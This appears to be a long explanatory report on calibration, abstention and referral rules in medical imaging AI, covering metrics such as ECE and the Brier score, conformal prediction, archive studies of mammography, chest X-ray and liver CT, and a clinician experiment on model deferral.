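Developers can't assume that the score that works best in another field will work best on medical images. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 ways of detecting unfamiliar images on 14 medical datasets and found that rankings from everyday photographs did not carry over, so a hospital has to compare scores on its own task.

### Measuring calibration

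A score can rank cases well and still be wrong as a probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration to mean that, among all answers with a confidence of p, the share that are correct is p. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. A confidence of 0.98 in a "normal" result means a cancer probability of 0.02, so two in 100 women with that score should have cancer.

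Guo and colleagues found that the networks of the time were less well calibrated than older, smaller ones, and usually overconfident. They attribute this to training, which continues to reduce the loss by raising a network's confidence even after the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly.

A reliability diagram shows how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers sort the model's answers into bins by stated confidence and plot the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The diagram does not show how many cases are in each bin, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may involve very few patients.

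Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 900 cases with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 93% right, and answers another 100 with a confidence of 0.80 and gets 60% right. It is wrong on 40 of the 100 less confident cases, twice as many as its confidence implies, yet the expected calibration error is only 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.038. If the service refers any case with more than a 25% chance of error, it will refer none of these 100, because their stated chance of error is 20%. The maximum calibration error shows the problem better because it is the largest gap, here 0.20, instead of the average.

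ECE is even less informative for screening. In the earlier example, women with a stated risk of 0.001, below the 0.002 threshold for clearing, had an actual risk of 0.004. That error adds at most 0.003 to the ECE. Studies often use 10 or 15 bins of equal width, which put almost every healthy woman in the same bin. A screening service needs narrow bins around its own thresholds, with enough cases in each to estimate the cancer rate.

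The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting disease as 1 and no disease as 0. A woman with cancer adds 0.04 if the model gave her a probability of 0.8, and 0.64 if it gave her 0.2. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also improves when a model better separates sick people from healthy ones. A program that gave every woman a cancer probability of 0.008, in a population where that is the true rate, would have an ECE of zero but be useless for deciding whom to recall. Its Brier score would be 0.0079, which looks excellent only because the disease is rare. A model's Brier score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of such a program.

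### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the most common correction for overconfidence. Developers divide every logit by a single number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. They choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit the outcomes on labelled cases the network did not train on. A temperature above 1 brings the class probabilities closer together, and *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that overconfident networks usually need a temperature in this range.

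In a model with two possible answers, the confidence depends only on the difference Δ between the two logits:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

If one image has a difference of 4 and another a difference of 2, their confidences are 0.98 and 0.88. With a temperature of 2, they become 0.88 and 0.73. The first image still ranks above the second, as it would at any temperature, so a service that declines the 20 cases in 100 with the lowest confidence will decline the same 20 before and after scaling.

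If the service declines every case below a fixed threshold of 0.9, it will keep the first image before temperature scaling and decline both images afterwards. Coverage falls, and selective risk may fall with it, but raising the threshold on the old scale would have had the same effect. Scaling therefore shifts the effective threshold without improving the choice of which cases to decline.

With three or more possible answers, temperature scaling can change the order in which cases rank by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* gives an example in which one image has two moderately weaker alternatives to its top answer and another has a single close alternative. When the temperature rises from 1 to 3, the first image's confidence falls from 0.58 to 0.41 and the second's falls from 0.51 to 0.43, so the second now ranks higher. Such swaps require an unusual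 combination of logits, so they rarely make much difference. Histogram binning, another calibration method, can make the ranking worse because it gives every case in a bin the same probability, leaving the system to choose among tied cases at random.

Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues show that recalibration can improve a network's probabilities without improving its ranking of cases. When test images resembled the training images, their network scored an abnormal gut image above a normal one 99.4% of the time. On images with other resolutions, this fell to 72.3%, and ECE rose from 0.015 to 0.172. Temperature scaling on labelled images from the new group reduced ECE to 0.036, so the probabilities matched the network's error rate more closely, but the 72.3% did not change and the network made just as many errors.

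### Why probabilities still matter

If calibration does not improve the ranking, a service might skip it and choose thresholds directly from labelled local cases. That works until the penalties or the population change and the service needs new thresholds. In the earlier example, a shortage of radiologists raised the penalty for referral from 1 to 5, which moved the lower threshold from 0.002 to 0.01. A service with calibrated probabilities can apply the new threshold at once, while one with uncalibrated scores must go back to its labelled cases to find which score corresponds to a 1% risk. A rule that compares the model's chance of error with the radiologist's also needs calibrated probabilities, so that both are in the same units.

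Calibration also helps investigators interpret decision records. Suppose the software cleared a woman with a score of 0.03, and she later developed cancer. If the score was calibrated, about three in 100 women with that score had cancer, and an investigator can ask whether the programme meant to accept that risk. If it was not, the score shows only where she fell on that software version's scale. The record must include the score for any of this to be checked. Alshamlan could not calculate a calibration error for the brain-tumour model because the probabilities had not been stored.

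### Correcting for prevalence

A model calibrated in one population can give badly wrong probabilities in another because the disease is rarer there. Suppose developers calibrate a mammography model on images in which 10% of women have cancer, and a screening programme uses it where 0.8% do. A score of 0.5 would mean a 50% chance of cancer in the first population but only about 7% in the programme, assuming that scores are distributed the same way in both populations among women with cancer and among women without it.

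The calculation uses odds, the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer. At 10% prevalence, the odds before looking at the image are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. A score of 0.5 means even odds, so the image has multiplied the odds by 9. In the screening programme, the starting odds are 0.008/0.992, or about 0.0081. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 0.073, so a score of 0.5 in the programme means a cancer risk of about 6.8%.

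The same correction applies to every score. In this programme, a true risk of 0.002 corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.027, and a true risk of 0.9 to a score of 0.992. A service that applied its thresholds of 0.002 and 0.9 to the uncorrected scores would refer many women it should clear. It would also recall women with a score of 0.9, even though their true risk is about 0.4 and the rule requires a radiologist to look first.

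Temperature scaling cannot correct this. It divides both logits by the same number, so a score of 0.5, which means the logits are equal, stays at 0.5. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) therefore also add a constant to each logit. They fit these constants by weighting each class's calibration cases by the class's new prevalence divided by its old one, which is 0.08 for cancers in this example and 1.10 for healthy women. Across 30 medical imaging tasks, this kept calibration error close to zero even when one class was up to ten times as common as another, while temperature scaling alone did not. The method needs an estimate of the new prevalence but no labelled images from the new site.

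This correction works only if the disease looks the same in both places. If the 10% came from a clinic for women with symptoms, many of the tumours were probably large, while screening finds smaller ones. A score of 0.5 would then not multiply the odds by 9 in the screening programme, so the corrected probability would be wrong. The correction also doesn't account for differences between machines, so sites like the British ones that had to reset the thresholds of Google's system still need to check the results against their own cases.

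Developers can create the same problem in training, where they often give the rarer class extra weight so that the network doesn't just predict the common one. If the weights make the cancer cases count as much in total as the healthy ones, the network learns as though half of all women had cancer. A score of 0.5 in the screening programme then means a risk of 0.8%, the same as the average woman's. Jebeli and colleagues weighted their classes this way, which may partly explain why one of their networks had an ECE of 0.257 for macular degeneration.

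### Thresholds with a guarantee

All these repairs improve the probabilities but provide no guarantee about the next patient. Conformal prediction does provide one, even when the model's probabilities are poor. For each image, it produces a set of plausible answers, which *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) compares to a doctor's differential diagnosis.

The usual version, split conformal prediction, starts with labelled calibration cases that the model did not train on. Suppose there are 999, and the service wants the set to contain the true answer 90% of the time. For each case, the service calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer, so a higher number means a worse prediction. It sorts these numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 900th as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.7, the set for a new image includes every answer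 with a probability of at least 0.3. An image with probabilities of 0.95 for normal and 0.05 for cancer gets a set containing only "normal". An image with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets both answers, and the service can refer it.

The method works because, if the new case is of the same kind as the 999, its number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. Stated exactly, with an error rate α chosen in advance, the guarantee is

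P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

provided that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Papers on the subject call this probability "coverage", although it has nothing to do with the share of cases that a model answers.

The probability is an average over new cases and over possible calibration sets. A hospital has only one calibration set, so the rate at which its prediction sets contain the true label can fall below the target (*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, 2026). With 999 calibration cases, that rate will usually be within two percentage points of a 90% target, but with 99 it can easily be off by six points. In the retinal study, prediction sets with a 90% target contained the true label between 86% and 95% of the time.

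The 90% guarantee is also an average over all images, so the error rate can exceed 10% on the images the model answers. A set with both answers always contains the correct one. If 400 of 1,000 images get both answers and 100 sets miss the correct answer, all 100 misses are among the 600 images with a single answer. The model's selective risk is then 17%, even though 90% of all the sets contain the correct answer.

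Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, address this by controlling errors among the answered cases directly. Their method, tried on head CT scans, sets one threshold for flagging a patient and another for clearing one, and declines everything in between. For each candidate clearing threshold, it counts the calibration cases that would be cleared and how many of them have the disease, then calculates an upper confidence limit for the true error rate. It starts from the strictest threshold and relaxes it for as long as this limit stays below the target. The share of cleared patients who have the disease will then be within the target with a high probability that the service chooses, such as 95%, again provided that the calibration cases represent future ones.

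Calibrating for a rare disease takes many cases. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.2% of cleared women have cancer, a programme needs 1,497 cleared calibration cases, none with cancer. If one of the cleared cases does have cancer, the programme needs about 2,370.

The choice of which error rate to limit also matters. In the earlier example of 7,000 answered mammograms, the model cleared 12 of the 50 women with cancer, but they made up only 0.17% of the women it cleared, which would meet the 0.2% target. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe their guarantee as covering the share of cleared patients who are healthy, but a formula in the same paper limits the share of diseased patients whom the model clears. The formula's requirement is much harder to meet in screening.

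### Where the guarantee stops

An average can hide complete failure in one group. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a method can reach 90% by succeeding on every familiar case and failing on every unfamiliar one. In screening, the program described earlier that labels every mammogram normal would exceed a 90% target while missing every cancer.

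One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, so that the guarantee holds for women with cancer as well as for women without it. But a programme with 8 cancers per 1,000 women must screen about 12,500 women to collect 100 cancers for calibration, and many more to provide separate guarantees by age or breast density. No finite dataset can provide a separate guarantee for every possible kind of patient.

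The guarantee can also fail when only the mix of patients changes. Suppose the sets contain the correct answer for 95% of women with fatty breasts and 75% of women with dense breasts. If a quarter of the women have dense breasts, the average is 90%. At another site that uses the same cutoff, where half the women have dense breasts, it is 85%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrated a similar failure. The guarantee held on the original test set but failed when the set was resampled to change the proportions of the classes. The guarantee also failed when the images came from a different source. The head CT study likewise missed its target for cleared patients on a second set of scans.

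Recalibrating on recent local cases would restore the guarantee, but screening programmes are slow to learn whether the women they sent home had cancer. If follow-up takes two years, the newest usable mammograms are two years old. A programme can run its current software on those images, but they will still differ from images taken on a machine it installed last month.

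## Tests on stored images

Most of the evidence on abstention comes from running a model on images that radiologists read years ago. Researchers already know what the radiologists decided and which patients proved to be ill, so they can try many abstention rules on the same patients without affecting anyone's care. They usually set the thresholds on one part of the archive and apply them unchanged to another. When a rule refers a case, they fill in the radiologists' original decision.

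### A Dutch archive

Verboom and colleagues tested their mammography model on stored examinations. According to RSNA, the archive held 41,469 examinations from 15,522 women screened in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. Double reading had found 332 cancers, and another 34 were interval cancers. The team split the women into two equal groups, used the first to set separate thresholds for the cancer score and its uncertainty, and tested those thresholds on the second.

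If the model had decided 38% of the examinations, the programme would have recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 under ordinary double reading. *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports how two other strategies performed on the same archive when the team set them to find about as many cancers.

| Strategy | Examinations radiologists read | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
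|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading of everything | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| AI alone | None | 52.8 | Similar |
| Radiologists read the higher scores | 91.1% | Similar | Similar |
| Radiologists read the uncertain cases | 61.9% | 23.6 | 6.6 |

On its own, the model was clearly worse than the radiologists. AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance* gives its sensitivity as 61.6% at the specificity of double reading, against 72.3% for the two radiologists. Among the examinations it was certain about, its sensitivity was 85.4%, against 88.9% for the radiologists. Those examinations included about 77 cancers, so the difference is roughly three women, too few to distinguish the model's performance from the radiologists'. A model that is worse than radiologists overall can therefore take over part of the reading, provided that there is a way to identify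 the examinations it reads well.

According to RSNA, Verboom noted that AI alone would make the decision to recall "19% of women". *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* gives the figure as 19.0% of the recalled women, which is about 4.5 per 1,000 screened, or 93 women in the test group. It can't be 19% of all the women screened, because the strategy recalls only 2.4% of them. Verboom said that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggested that radiologists could also check the AI's recalls. That would add fewer than 100 examinations to the 12,800 or so that they would read anyway, and about 7,800 women would still have their mammograms read only by AI.

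Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain score, so two radiologists would usually still read their examinations, while older women with fatty breasts would more often have no radiologist read theirs. Referring uncertain examinations to radiologists may also help less than it seems to. In Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom says that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the model was uncertain about. The reported rates imply that double reading found roughly six in ten of the cancers in that group, compared with nearly nine in ten among the certain examinations.

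In *When AI Knows Its Limits*, an editorial accompanying the study, the radiologist Pascal Baltzer (2025) went too far in calling the model's output "consistently accurate" on the four examinations in ten that it would decide. At the radiologists' specificity, the model missed about one cancer in seven among them. These examinations included that of the 52-year-old woman whose early cancer the model would have cleared with certainty.

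### Where the saving comes from

Verboom's team tried eight measures of uncertainty. The best was the entropy of the cancer probability for the most suspicious region of the breast, and measures that took more computing did no better. With only two possible answers, this entropy depends only on the region's score. Under this rule, the model decides cases where the score is very low or very high and refers everything in between, much as Vara does.

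The model's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen woman without it, was 0.96 for certain examinations and 0.87 for uncertain ones. Part of this gap arises because the uncertain examinations are those with middling scores, and leaving those out would make almost any model look better at separating the two groups. The comparison with radiologists reading the same examinations is more informative.

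Even if the uncertainty measure is only a transformed score, the two strategies can give different results because they let the model do different things. Score routing, which left 91.1% of the reading to radiologists, only lets the model clear women. On stored data, it can therefore never find a cancer that double reading missed, so nothing offsets the loss when it clears a woman with a low-scoring cancer. The team set its thresholds to find at least as many cancers as double reading, and a few low-scoring cancers are enough to keep such a threshold very strict. The uncertainty rule can offset a loss by recalling a woman whose cancer both radiologists overlooked. This probably accounts for some of its advantage, and some of that could disappear if radiologists had to confirm every AI recall.

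The Norwegian screening programme could save a great deal of reading with an AI score alone if it accepted a small loss in cancer detection. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* used 122,969 Norwegian examinations, each with an AI score from 1 to 10. If the programme had cleared examinations with scores of 1 to 5 and double read the rest, it would have halved its reading. Recalls would have fallen from 3.2% to 2.6%, and cancers found at screening from 0.61% to 0.60%, a loss of about a dozen. If it had double read only examinations with a score of 10, detection would have fallen to 0.53%, a loss of about 100 cancers. Even the first strategy would have failed the Dutch requirement.

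The saving also depends on how many people read each mammogram to begin with. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would probably differ in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each examination.

### One finding at a time

A chest X-ray is checked for several findings at once, whereas a mammogram is checked mainly for one. In *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) describe a model that can decline each finding separately. It gives a probability for an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs (effusion), fluid within them (oedema) and consolidation, where something such as pus has filled the air spaces. The model then calculates the entropy of each probability, a measure of uncertainty, and declines any finding whose entropy is above a threshold.

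Suppose the probabilities for one X-ray are 0.95 for an enlarged heart, 0.55 for effusion, 0.10 for oedema and 0.30 for consolidation. The entropies are 0.29, 0.99, 0.47 and 0.88. If the model refers any finding with entropy above 0.9, it reports an enlarged heart, rules out oedema and consolidation, and leaves the effusion to a radiologist. A rule for the whole image would have to refer all four findings or none.

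To have the model answer 70% of cases, developers set the threshold at the value that 70% of the entropies on earlier cases fall below. They can set one threshold for all findings together or a separate one for each. With a shared threshold, nearly all the refusals may be for one difficult finding, while separate thresholds make the model decline 30% of cases even for a finding it handles well.

The team later tested separate refusals on three public collections: 11,212 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 8,185 from MIMIC-CXR and 5,000 from PadChest. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so that the many normal images would not hide missed disease. ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (2026), the team's notes on a revised manuscript, gives gains of 0.04 to 0.09 on the NIH images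 at 70% coverage. Yesil's summary of the version published in *Scientific Reports*, *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (2026), gives gains of 0.07 to 0.09, or 25% to 36% of the balanced error.

The two sets of figures in Yesil's summary also allow a rough estimate of the remaining error. Balanced error fell from about 25% to 16% if the largest gain corresponds to the largest relative reduction, and from 28% to 21% if the smallest gain corresponds to the smallest relative reduction. The model was still often wrong on the findings it answered. Performance improved on the other two collections too, and when the team left one collection out of training and tested on it, so the improvement is unlikely to be specific to one dataset.

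Coverage of 70% per finding can also leave a radiologist with far more than 30% of the X-rays. If refusals for the four findings were independent, only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of X-rays would have an answer for every finding, and a radiologist would open the other 76%. If all the refusals fell on the same X-rays, the radiologist would open only 30%. The true share depends on how often the difficult findings occur together, and a hospital planning its staffing needs to know that share more than the coverage for each finding.

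### Large percentages from few images

DEGRE, a system that Hong and colleagues tested on twelve medical datasets, replaces the fixed threshold with a small second network called a gate. The gate takes two inputs for each image: the highest probability in an ensemble's averaged prediction, and the entropy of that prediction. They train it on images not used to train the ensemble, labelled by whether the ensemble got each one right. The gate estimates the chance that the ensemble is wrong about a new image, and the system declines the image if that chance is too high. An administrator can set a desired accuracy and refusal rate, and the software looks for the threshold that comes closest to both.

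The average reduction of 68.2% in AURC is less impressive in absolute terms. On one set of brain-tumour scans, AURC with five ensemble members fell by a third, but only from 0.0003 to 0.0002. On a set of CT scans for bleeding in the brain, it fell from 0.0221 to 0.0043, but much of that difference comes from coverages that the system would not have used. At the thresholds the team used on the CT scans, the gate had an error rate of 4.6% after declining 7.4% of images, while the ordinary ensemble had an error rate of 5.2% after declining 4.6%.

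Another head CT dataset probably had only 30 test images, since all its refusal rates are multiples of one thirtieth. If so, DEGRE declined two images and the ordinary ensemble declined five, and each made two errors on the images it answered. Three fewer referrals out of 30 would matter if the difference held up on thousands of scans, but a test set this small cannot show whether it does.

It is also unclear why the gate works. Hong and colleagues describe its second input as the ensemble's disagreement, but that input is the total entropy, which also includes uncertainty the members share. On tasks with two possible answers, such as bleeding or no bleeding, it adds no information to the first input. If the gate always estimates a higher chance of error at lower confidence, it must rank these cases exactly as the ordinary score does. Its gains on such tasks must therefore come from a rule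 that doesn't follow this pattern, from how the system weights the ensemble's members, or from chance. Giving the gate each member's prediction would better test whether disagreement helps.

### Scans that every model gets wrong

Combining models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, tested this with three very different kinds of network. Each learned to outline liver tumours on CT scans of the same 103 patients. The team then ran all three on scans from 133 patients in two other collections and scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is 0 when the outline misses the tumour completely and 1 when it matches an expert's.

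All three networks did badly on the new scans, largely on the same patients. Small tumours were the main reason. Only 1.9% of the training patients had less than 5 millilitres of tumour, against 31.4% of the 118 patients in the larger new collection. In that group, the networks failed completely in 61% to 76% of cases. Combining different designs did not help. Averaging the two better networks moved the mean Dice from 0.366 to 0.364, and averaging all three did no better.

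Declining cases improved the results much more. The team ranked the scans by the network's average confidence within its own outline and referred the least certain ones to a radiologist. When the best network handled 70% of the larger collection, its mean Dice rose to 0.516 and complete failures fell from 28.8% to 7.2%. At 50% coverage, no complete failures remained. The 35 patients referred at 70% coverage had a median tumour volume of 1.9 millilitres, compared with 27 millilitres for the others. A radiologist would therefore see most of the scans on which the network had failed, although the network itself was no better at small tumours.

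Choosing which scans to refer was easier in this test than it would be in a clinic. The network outlined nothing in 22 of the 118 scans, and the rule gave these a confidence of zero and referred them first. Removing them was enough to raise the mean Dice from 0.366 to 0.450. The test included only patients with at least one tumour, so an empty result was always an error. In a clinic that also scans healthy livers, an empty result is often correct, and referring every one would send many healthy people's scans for review.

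The confidence score was also much less useful for the transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image to each other. It never returned an empty result, but in 26 of the 118 scans it outlined tissue that did not overlap the tumour at all. In these complete failures, its highest probability anywhere in the scan averaged about 0.98. At 50% coverage, its mean Dice was 0.392, compared with about 0.62 for the other two networks. A hospital that switched networks and kept the same referral rule could lose much of the protection without noticing.

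A system can also try to improve a doubtful outline instead of referring it. Alshamlan describes work by Fidon and colleagues in which an explicit fail-safe mechanism improved a standard network's outlines on 540 fetal brain scans from 13 centres.

### Adding confidence to a closed product

Hospitals often buy software that they cannot retrain or inspect. If the product gives a score, a separate rule can learn when to rely on it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, presented an influential early example called CoDoC. It learns from the product's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each past case, and does not need the image. On stored British mammograms, it cut false positives by 25% compared with double reading, without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest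 X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial products.

Other products give only a yes or a no, so CoDoC cannot be used with them. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI Using an Ensembled Monitoring Model*, run a group of their own networks alongside such a product, each looking for bleeding on the same head CT. If the product reports a bleed and all the networks agree, the monitor marks the answer as reliable, and if most disagree, as doubtful. In a test on 2,919 CT studies, the monitor could sort the product's answers by confidence without access to its internal workings.

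This gives a hospital a way to refer doubtful cases without the vendor's help. However, the hospital has to maintain and update a second system, and decide how many networks must disagree before a case is referred. The monitor may also miss the same small bleeds as the product, since networks with different designs failed on the same small tumours in the liver study. If both miss a bleed, their agreement would make the wrong answer look safer. Training the monitor on different patients from the product's may help more than giving it a different design, but a vendor may not disclose which patients it used.

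### The same threshold at another hospital

A threshold that refers 30% of cases at one hospital may refer a very different share elsewhere. Kutlu and colleagues set thresholds on the smaller of their two new collections and applied them unchanged to the larger one. Two of the networks answered 8 to 13 percentage points more cases than intended. The transformer was supposed to answer 70% but answered 40.7%, so it would have referred 70 patients instead of 35. The thresholds came from only 15 scans, so some of the mismatch is probably due to chance, but a hospital with few local cases would have the same problem.

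Answering too many cases may be more dangerous than declining too many, because it is less likely to be noticed. A department will complain if its referrals suddenly double, but it may be pleased if they fall by a third.

Label quality can also shift a threshold, as the head CT study by Angelopoulos and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital illustrates. For one set of 827 scans, a neuroradiologist with more than 30 years' experience examined each scan and decided whether it showed a serious abnormality. For another set of 9,122, software extracted the answer from the written report and a neuroradiologist checked it. They set their thresholds on 3,000 scans from the larger set and tested them on the rest of that set and on the 827.

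On the larger set, the method met its targets. On the carefully labelled one, it flagged patients accurately enough but cleared too many who had abnormalities. The target was for 95% of cleared patients to be free of abnormalities, but the true share was between 87.3% and 94.2%, depending on how the software combined the scores from a scan's many slices. At the low end, 127 of every 1,000 cleared patients had an abnormality, when the target allowed 50. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the labels. Ordinary reports are more likely to miss abnormalities, so the calibration scans made clearing patients look safer than it was, and adding thousands of scans with the same flaw would not have fixed the problem.

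In this study's best-known result, false positives fell from 233 to 8 while the model abstained on 14% of scans. Angelopoulos and colleagues give these as 45% and 5%, which appear to be the shares of flagged scans that were false alarms. If so, flagged scans fell from about 520 to about 160, and correctly flagged scans from about 285 to about 150. Nearly half of the true abnormalities that the original threshold flagged would then no longer have been flagged. A radiologist still reads any of these scans that the model declined, but without the early warning that the tool was meant to give.

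They also compared their method with a rule that a neuroradiologist designed by hand. The rule flagged a scan if at least three slices had a probability of 0.9 or more, cleared it if no more than one slice was above 0.6, and declined the rest. On the 827 scans, 92% of those it flagged had an abnormality, but on the larger set only 70% did. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the drop to a different mix of patients. Some of the drop could also come from the labels, since a correct flag counts as a false alarm if the original report missed the abnormality.

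### Models that answer in words

General-purpose AI models can now write a diagnosis or a report from a scan. They can also decline by writing "I don't know", but many tests don't reward this. If a test counts only correct answers, a guess can gain a point but never lose one, so the best strategy is to answer everything.

RadLE-A, a test with 200 radiology cases, gives a model zero for "I don't know" and lowers its ranking for confident wrong guesses, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. In a simplified version, a model gains one point for a right answer and loses one for a wrong answer. A model that answers all 200 cases and gets 110 right scores 20. Another that answers 120 and gets 90 right scores 60, although it has solved fewer cases. Under these rules, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more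 likely to be right than wrong, which is Chow's rule with a penalty built into the test.

The top model depended on the scoring method. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led on the main measure, which rewards reliable answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, close to that of human experts, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at judging when to answer. A hospital choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have picked a different model from a hospital most concerned about confident errors.

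A model may need to decline a case because the diagnosis is difficult, but also because an upload failed, the image shows the wrong body part, or a single view is not enough to answer the question. A conventional classifier cannot run without an image, so a failed upload produces an error. A model that writes text can still produce a fluent report from the request alone, using details such as a cough and a fever. A high score on diagnostic cases therefore does not show that a model would notice a missing image.

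To test for this, researchers can take cases that a model answers well, remove or swap the image, and count how often it still gives a diagnosis. They also need to test the intact cases, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. When the evidence is partial, such as a single frontal X-ray that cannot settle a question, the right response may be to report what is visible and decline the rest, as the chest X-ray model does with separate findings.

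### Old readings and selected images

Where the Dutch rule referred a case, the study reused the original readings. By design, double reading and the new strategy therefore have identical results on 62% of the examinations, which included about 110 cancers in the test group. If radiologists' detection rate for those cancers were three percentage points lower under the new strategy, they would miss about three more, which is more than the whole difference in detection that the study measured.

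If the Norwegian programme had cleared the examinations with scores in the lower half, cancer would have been about twice as common in the remaining examinations as in the full set, and radiologists might have recalled women more readily as a result. In the Dutch study, cancer prevalence was similar in uncertain and certain examinations (8.6 and 9.8 per 1,000), but dense breasts were more common in the uncertain group. Such mammograms may take longer to read, so reading 38% fewer examinations may not save 38% of the time. The study did not measure reading times, and Verboom's team plans a prospective study.

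Stored data also cannot show what would have happened to women whom only the AI would have recalled. If the software detects a tumour that is not diagnosed until three years later, a study with two years of follow-up counts the recall as a false alarm. The Norwegian study gives a sense of the uncertainty. If the AI had cleared the women with scores in the lower half, screening would have found cancer in 0.60% of women, or up to 0.63% if further tests had found the interval cancers among those selected for a consensus meeting.

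Stored images are often tidier than those in a working hospital. The liver study had no healthy livers. The Dutch mammograms all came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, and the newest were taken in 2018. An archive also leaves out images that were never stored or that researchers could not match to an outcome. In the Scottish service, software faults and exclusion rules left thousands of women without an AI result. Coverage of 38% in an archive would be lower in a service like that, because some examinations would never reach the model.

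## Experiments with clinicians

Estimates of reduced reading based on stored images, such as the 38% cut RSNA reported for the Dutch model, assume that clinicians decide referred cases as they would without the model. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption directly.

### When the model defers

The 259 clinicians recruited for the study came from hospitals in nine US states. About seven in ten were senior doctors, and most of the rest were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each worked online through nine cases drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians rated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be contributing to the respiratory failure, then chose treatments. At least four physicians had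 reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct diagnoses.

The clinicians read the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of a model's scores, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores most likely to mislead them. Before continuing, the second group had to answer a question correctly to show they understood that the message did not mean the condition was absent.

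The researchers chose which 28 of the model's 135 predictions to hide by hand, without using a confidence score. The model was right on only 10% of the hidden predictions, compared with 91% of the rest. Hiding them reduced coverage to 79% and removed about 25 of the model's roughly 35 errors. The brain-tumour model described earlier avoided only 12 of its 34 errors by declining cases. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a very good abstention rule. A real rule would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

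The main results cover only the 28 selected predictions:

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnostic decisions | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions missed, among those present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions diagnosed, among those absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Treatments given, among those not needed | 38% | 53% | 40% |

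Hiding the bad scores brought diagnostic accuracy nearly back to its level without AI, but the clinicians made different mistakes. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18% that could be due to chance. Missed treatments showed a statistically significant relative increase of 35%.

The clinicians still benefited from the scores they could see. On the 107 predictions that were mostly right, their accuracy rose from 80% without AI to 86% in the group with abstention. Weighting all 135 predictions equally gives an accuracy of about 77% without AI, 79% with every score shown and 81% with the bad ones hidden. Abstention therefore improved overall accuracy, but clinicians missed more disease where the model declined.

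Jabbour and colleagues attribute the drop to 56% to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. However, they measured it on predictions chosen because they were wrong. Anyone who gives a model's advice any weight will do worse on those cases, even if they give it the right amount. The drop shows that wrong advice does harm, but only results across all cases can show whether clinicians trusted the model too much.

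### Why clinicians might miss more

Jabbour and colleagues suggest three reasons for the extra misses. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had passed the check. They may have paid more attention to the conditions that still had scores (availability bias). Or the message may have made the case seem harder and prompted slower, more analytic thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors.

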